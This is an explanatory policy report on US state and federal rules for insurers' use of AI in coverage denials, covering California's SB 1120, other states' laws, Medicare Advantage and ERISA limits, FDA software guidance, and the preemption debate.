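Laws that seem to require human review can demand very different things. Suppose an insurer's AI finds no mention of physical therapy in a patient's notes and recommends denying her knee scan. A weak law requires only that a person sign the denial, even without opening the notes. A stronger law requires a qualified clinician to examine her record before deciding. The strictest laws forbid the insurer from using AI to deny the scan, even if a person carefully checks the result.

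Either a signature or a clinician's examination could count as the human review that many of Pew's respondents wanted.

### California's SB 1120

California requires a clinician's review and bars AI from issuing denials. Gov. Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 1120, in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The California Medical Association, the state's main doctors' group, sponsored the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

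The central clause of the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The clinician must consider the doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

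California already barred any "individual" without such a license from denying care as medically unnecessary. An insurer might have argued that a computer program is not an individual, but SB 1120 removes that argument.

The law is less clear on whether AI may approve care without a clinician. The ban covers only denials, delays and modifications, and the older rule requires a license only to deny or modify a request. But SB 1120 also reserves every "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and an approval is arguably one. If approvals needed a clinician, patients would lose the instant approvals that supporters see as a main benefit of AI.

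SB 1120 also requires the AI to base its output on the patient's own history, the circumstances the doctor describes and other relevant information in the record. The AI cannot rely solely on a "group dataset". For example, an insurer could not end a woman's nursing care on day 17 just because similar patients usually go home by then, though its software could use data on their recoveries as one input.

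Insurers that use AI to review requests have several other duties:

- They must apply the AI fairly and prevent unlawful discrimination.
- They must let state regulators inspect it.
- They must review its performance periodically and correct problems.
- They must use patients' data only for its stated purpose.
- They must ensure that the AI does not harm patients, directly or indirectly.

The duty to prevent harm is broad. Most wrong denials can harm someone, so a strict reading would make an insurer answerable for every mistake its AI contributed to. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) repeats the duty without defining harm, but it is more specific about discrimination. Insurers that receive federal money must keep checking their software for the risk of discrimination by race, color,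 national origin, sex, age or disability, and reduce that risk.

SB 1120 covers the health plans and insurers that California regulates, including specialized ones such as dental plans, and the companies they hire to review requests. According to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, it also covers private plans in Medi-Cal, the state's program for people with low incomes, as long as this doesn't jeopardize federal funding.

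### Other states' laws

In 2026, seven states passed laws on insurers' use of AI, joining six with earlier laws, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The table compares all 13 states except Connecticut. Its entries for the 2026 laws, from Alabama to Washington, follow the summaries in Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

| State | In force from | Main rule | Standard for a denial |
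|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care; a clinician decides after considering the record | Clinician examines the record; AI may not deny |
| Maryland | October 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or modify care | AI may not deny |
| Texas | January 2026, as plans begin or renew | Automated systems may not make a denial, "wholly or partly" | AI may not deny |
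| Nebraska | January 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis of a denial; a physician decides | Clinician decides, but depth of review unclear |
| Arizona | July 2026 | The insurer's medical director reviews each denial and uses independent judgment | Clinician examines the case |
| Alabama | October 2026 | AI may not make a coverage decision alone; decisions must reflect the patient's circumstances | A person takes part |
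| Colorado | January 2027 | A qualified professional reviews any denial that AI proposes | Clinician reviews the case |
| Georgia | January 2027 | Coverage decisions may not rest solely on AI | A person takes part |
| Illinois | January 2028 | A person makes or reviews each decision to pay for a cheaper service than the one billed | A person reviews the claim |
| Iowa | July 2026 | AI may review a request first but may not be the sole basis of a denial | A person takes part |
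| Utah | January 2027 | The reviewer of a denial uses independent medical judgment | Clinician examines the case |
| Washington | June 2026 | Only a licensed clinician may deny; AI may not be the sole means | Clinician decides, but depth of review unclear |

Rules against using AI as the "sole basis" of a denial are the easiest to satisfy. An insurer in Georgia or Iowa could argue that it complied because an employee looked at the AI's recommendation and agreed. A court might expect more, but these summaries don't specify how much review the employee must do.

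The rules in Georgia and Alabama apply to coverage decisions in general, so they may also stop AI from approving care on its own. Iowa's limit is narrower and covers only denials, delays and downgrades.

Texas goes furthest toward keeping AI out of denials, though its final law, *S.B. No. 815*, still allows AI for fraud detection and administrative support. An earlier version would also have barred insurers from using AI to suggest or help make a denial. Legislators dropped those words, so an insurer could argue that AI may recommend a denial if a person makes it. A patient could reply that AI has "partly" made any denial in which the reviewer followed its advice. The answer matters because automation bias begins with a recommendation.

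Arizona's House approved a version of *House Bill 2175* that banned the use of AI in denials based on medical judgment, but the Arizona Legislature's final *House Bill 2175* (2025) doesn't mention AI. It requires the medical director to review each denial and not rely solely on a recommendation from any source. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) lists Arizona among states that prohibit insurers from using AI to deny care. That overstates the law, which lets a director consider an AI's advice and agree with it.

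Arizona also used to require the medical director who made a denial to sign it, according to an Arizona Legislature (2025) fact sheet. The state dropped the signature requirement in September 2025 but still makes insurers record which director was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. A director's name gives the state someone to question, but it is poor evidence that the director read the file.

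### How states enforce the rules

California has the most detailed enforcement powers of these states. Its managed care regulator can fine a health plan for each failure, after notice and a chance for a hearing, and checks compliance during regular inspections. A willful violation by a health plan is a crime. In Texas, the insurance commissioner can audit an insurer's use of automated systems at any time. Maryland's commissioner can inspect insurers' AI, and insurers must review the AI's performance every quarter, according to Gordon Feinblatt's *Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS*. Washington's law also provides for audits by the insurance commissioner, the National Law Review reports.

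It is not clear whether any state has penalized an insurer under these AI rules. Most states have had little time to bring cases. Four of the seven laws from 2026 are not yet in force, and Alabama's took effect only in October.

A regulator could easily prove that no clinician took part in a denial, but would find it much harder to prove that one took part without thinking. Inspectors would need the software's logs as well as the denial letters. If the logs showed that a reviewer denied 300 requests in an eight-hour day, that person spent at most 96 seconds on each, on average. The state could then ask how anyone examined a long medical record in that time. It could also give reviewers wrong recommendations to test whether they catch them.

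### Medicare's rule for private plans

Medicare Advantage plans must consider the individual patient's circumstances when they decide whether care is medically necessary. The factors listed in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, include Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. The government amended this part of the regulations in April 2026 but kept these requirements.

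CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) explains how Medicare Advantage coverage rules apply to AI. A plan may use software to help make a coverage decision, but it breaks the rules if the software relies on a large dataset instead of the patient's own circumstances. CMS gives an example that closely resembles the dispute over UnitedHealth's nH Predict. A plan may use a program to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but it cannot end payment based on that prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that they no longer need that level of care.

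A plan also cannot refuse a hospital admission on the basis of AI alone. Plans must publish any coverage criteria they add to Medicare's own and apply them as published, so an AI system can't gradually tighten the criteria as it learns from new cases.

A separate Medicare regulation requires a physician or other suitable professional to review any full or partial denial for lack of medical necessity before the plan issues it, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. The reviewer needs a current license and knowledge of Medicare's criteria. But Medicare lets the reviewer see the AI's recommendation first and sets no minimum time for the review.

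*AI-Generated Denials*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, notes that the 2024 Senate staff report *Refusal of Recovery* criticized CMS for not explaining clearly enough how plans should separate predictions from decisions about patients. CMS had proposed additional AI guardrails for these plans but announced in April 2025 that it would not finalize them (CMS, 2025). Plans still had to judge each patient individually and have a clinician review denials.

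CMS can fine a plan or stop it from enrolling new members. Patients mainly protect themselves through appeals. If a plan ends coverage of a patient's care in a nursing facility, the patient can file a fast-track appeal, in which the plan has to prove that its decision is correct and explain its reasons in detail. Patients who know this might be more willing to appeal.

Federal standards override nearly all state rules for Medicare Advantage plans, so state laws don't strengthen these protections. For example, a retired Texan in such a plan is covered by Medicare's rules on AI, not the stricter Texas ban.

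### Why state laws miss many employer plans

The Texas law protects workers whose employers buy health insurance, but not those in self-funded plans, even if the same insurer uses the same AI for both. When an employer buys insurance, the insurer pays claims with its own money. In a self-funded plan, the employer pays the claims and hires the insurer only to process them.

The reason is a federal law from 1974, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA). It overrides state laws that relate to employers' benefit plans, except laws that regulate insurance, so states can regulate the policy the bakery buys. But ERISA also prevents states from treating a self-funded plan as an insurance company, so the exception does not help the retailer's employee.

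Well over half of US workers with health coverage from an employer are in self-funded plans, so state laws leave a much larger gap than the list of 13 states suggests. Illinois explicitly excluded self-funded ERISA plans from its 2026 law, according to Becker's, but other states' laws face the same federal limit even without an explicit exclusion.

ERISA does not cover most church plans or plans for state and local government workers, so states can regulate those plans. Washington's law covers public employee health plans, according to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*.

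Workers in self-funded plans have some federal protection. If a denial involves medical judgment and the worker appeals, the plan must consult a health professional with suitable training who took no part in the first decision. But federal rules don't require a clinician to make the original denial. Few people appeal, so most denials could become final without this review. A worker who sues can usually recover the denied benefit but not compensation for harm from going without care.

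A person can't tell from the insurer's name whether their plan is "self-funded" or "fully insured", but they can ask their employer.

### When medical software is a device

The main federal check on AI in medical decisions applies to the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The maker of such software often needs the FDA's permission to sell it, and usually gets that permission by showing that the software is similar to a product already on the market. The FDA generally lets doctors decide how to use the product.

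In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. Software must meet four criteria to qualify:

1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
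3. It supports a clinician's decision, for example by recommending a test or treatment.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the reasons for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not have to rely mainly on the software.

The FDA treats AI that looks for cancer in a mammogram as a medical device, even if two radiologists check every result. A program that reads a written record and suggests diagnoses to a doctor may be exempt if it explains its suggestions. Software for patients generally counts as a medical device, according to the CITI Program, a provider of research training. Utah can suspend its own licensing rules for AI that renews prescriptions, but not the FDA's rules.

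The FDA relaxed its guidance on software that advises clinicians on January 6, 2026. The 2022 guidance generally treated software as a medical device if the software gave a clinician one specific answer instead of a list of options. One concern was that a doctor who sees a single answer may accept it without considering others. Under the new guidance, the FDA will not enforce device requirements on software that gives one recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

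The FDA's change is a promise about enforcement, not a new exemption in the law, so the agency could reverse it without Congress. The National Law Review notes that the FDA also made the change without first seeking public comment.

Critics of the 2022 guidance, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. They said this held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Their objection is reasonable when only one treatment makes sense, because listing worse options would waste the doctor's time. But software can wrongly conclude that there is only one good option, and then the doctor has no list of alternatives to prompt a second thought.

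The fourth criterion offers limited protection against this because it concerns whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether anyone does. An explanation can also make a mistake more convincing, as the medical passages did in Chanda and colleagues' study.

### State limits on AI in treatment

States license doctors and therapists, so they can limit what AI does in treatment. Illinois did this for mental health in August 2025. Its law bars AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, but licensed therapists may use AI for support tasks such as scheduling and notes. A company that breaks the law can be fined up to $10,000 per violation.

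The Illinois law is closer to a ban than to a requirement for human review. A therapist there can't hand a patient over to a chatbot and check the transcript afterward. Supporters can point out that a suicidal patient may need help before anyone reads the transcript. But some people who can't find or afford a therapist may lose a service they would have used, or turn to a general chatbot that no therapist supervises.

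A 2026 Colorado law will bar insurers from covering psychotherapy delivered by AI starting in January 2027, according to Becker's. Patients could still pay for it themselves.

### Telling patients about AI

Most Americans want to know when AI is involved in their care, but disclosure laws cover only parts of that care. California requires healthcare providers to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's health and to explain how to reach a person. Messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed are exempt, according to a California Legislature analysis.

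If a clinic uses AI to draft an explanation of a patient's blood test, it must tell the patient that AI wrote it, unless a doctor reads the draft before the clinic sends it. The rule applies only to messages, so a hospital doesn't have to disclose that AI helped a radiologist read a scan. Most of Pew's respondents wanted broader disclosure than this, since the survey question made no exception for results that a doctor had checked.

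Texas has a broader rule for diagnosis. Since September 2025, practitioners there who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell their patients and review the records AI creates. This would cover many uses that California's rule misses.

Insurers have separate disclosure duties. In Nebraska, they must disclose their use of AI to the state, doctors, patients and the public, according to a second FindLaw page. From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to disclose their use of AI to the state insurance department and on their websites, PYMNTS reports. In California, insurers must describe their AI in written policies that patients can request.

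Patients can't learn from a general notice on a website whether AI contributed to their own denial. California's rules for denial letters require the clinical reasons and the criteria used, but don't require any mention of AI. The patient's doctor must also receive the name and direct phone number of the clinician responsible. Washington requires insurers to disclose the reviewer's credentials and specialty, according to the National Law Review. These details give the doctor a specific person to challenge, which may be more useful than a statement that AI was used.

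### The dispute over federal preemption

Congress could preempt some of these state laws, meaning replace them with a national rule. As of May 2026, Congress had passed no significant law on AI in healthcare, while states had passed many, according to Holland & Knight (2026). By December, proposals to override state AI laws were still under debate, and none had displaced the state insurance rules.

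President Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the state laws stay in force unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte (R-Calif.) and Lori Trahan (D-Mass.) released a draft House bill that would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits of the largest AI developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates objected and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

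The House draft would probably leave most insurance rules in place. It covers state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. SB 1120 and similar laws limit how insurers use AI, whoever developed it.

Senate negotiators were working on a different draft in September. It would require AI companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft's effect on coverage decisions would depend on its wording, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 generally protects state insurance laws from federal laws that are not specifically about insurance. Congress can set that protection aside if it says so clearly.

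Supporters of one national rule argue that companies can't easily follow dozens of different ones, and the table of state laws gives this some support. A national insurer that uses AI to recommend denials has to work out what "partly" means in Texas, what "independent judgment" requires in Arizona and what it must disclose in Nebraska. It could follow the strictest rule everywhere, but then one state would in effect set policy for the others. Patients' protection also depends on where they live and who pays their claims.

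Defenders of state laws reply that states are acting on a problem Congress has left alone. Public Citizen's *State Legislation Regulating Use of AI in Healthcare Coverage Decisions* argues that states should act urgently because AI has increased denials, often wrongly. Good evidence on how many denials are wrong is still missing, but that is also a reason to let states inspect the software. If several states try different standards, researchers can compare the results. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, patients with state-regulated insurance would lose protection.

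Congress could set a national minimum for how health plans handle denials and let states keep stricter rules, as it did for health privacy under HIPAA. For example, it could require every health plan to have a qualified clinician examine the record before a denial. That would protect workers in self-funded plans, which state insurance laws generally can't regulate, and Texas could keep its stricter ban for the insurers it regulates. Insurers would still have to follow different rules in different states, so this would not satisfy companies that want a single standard.
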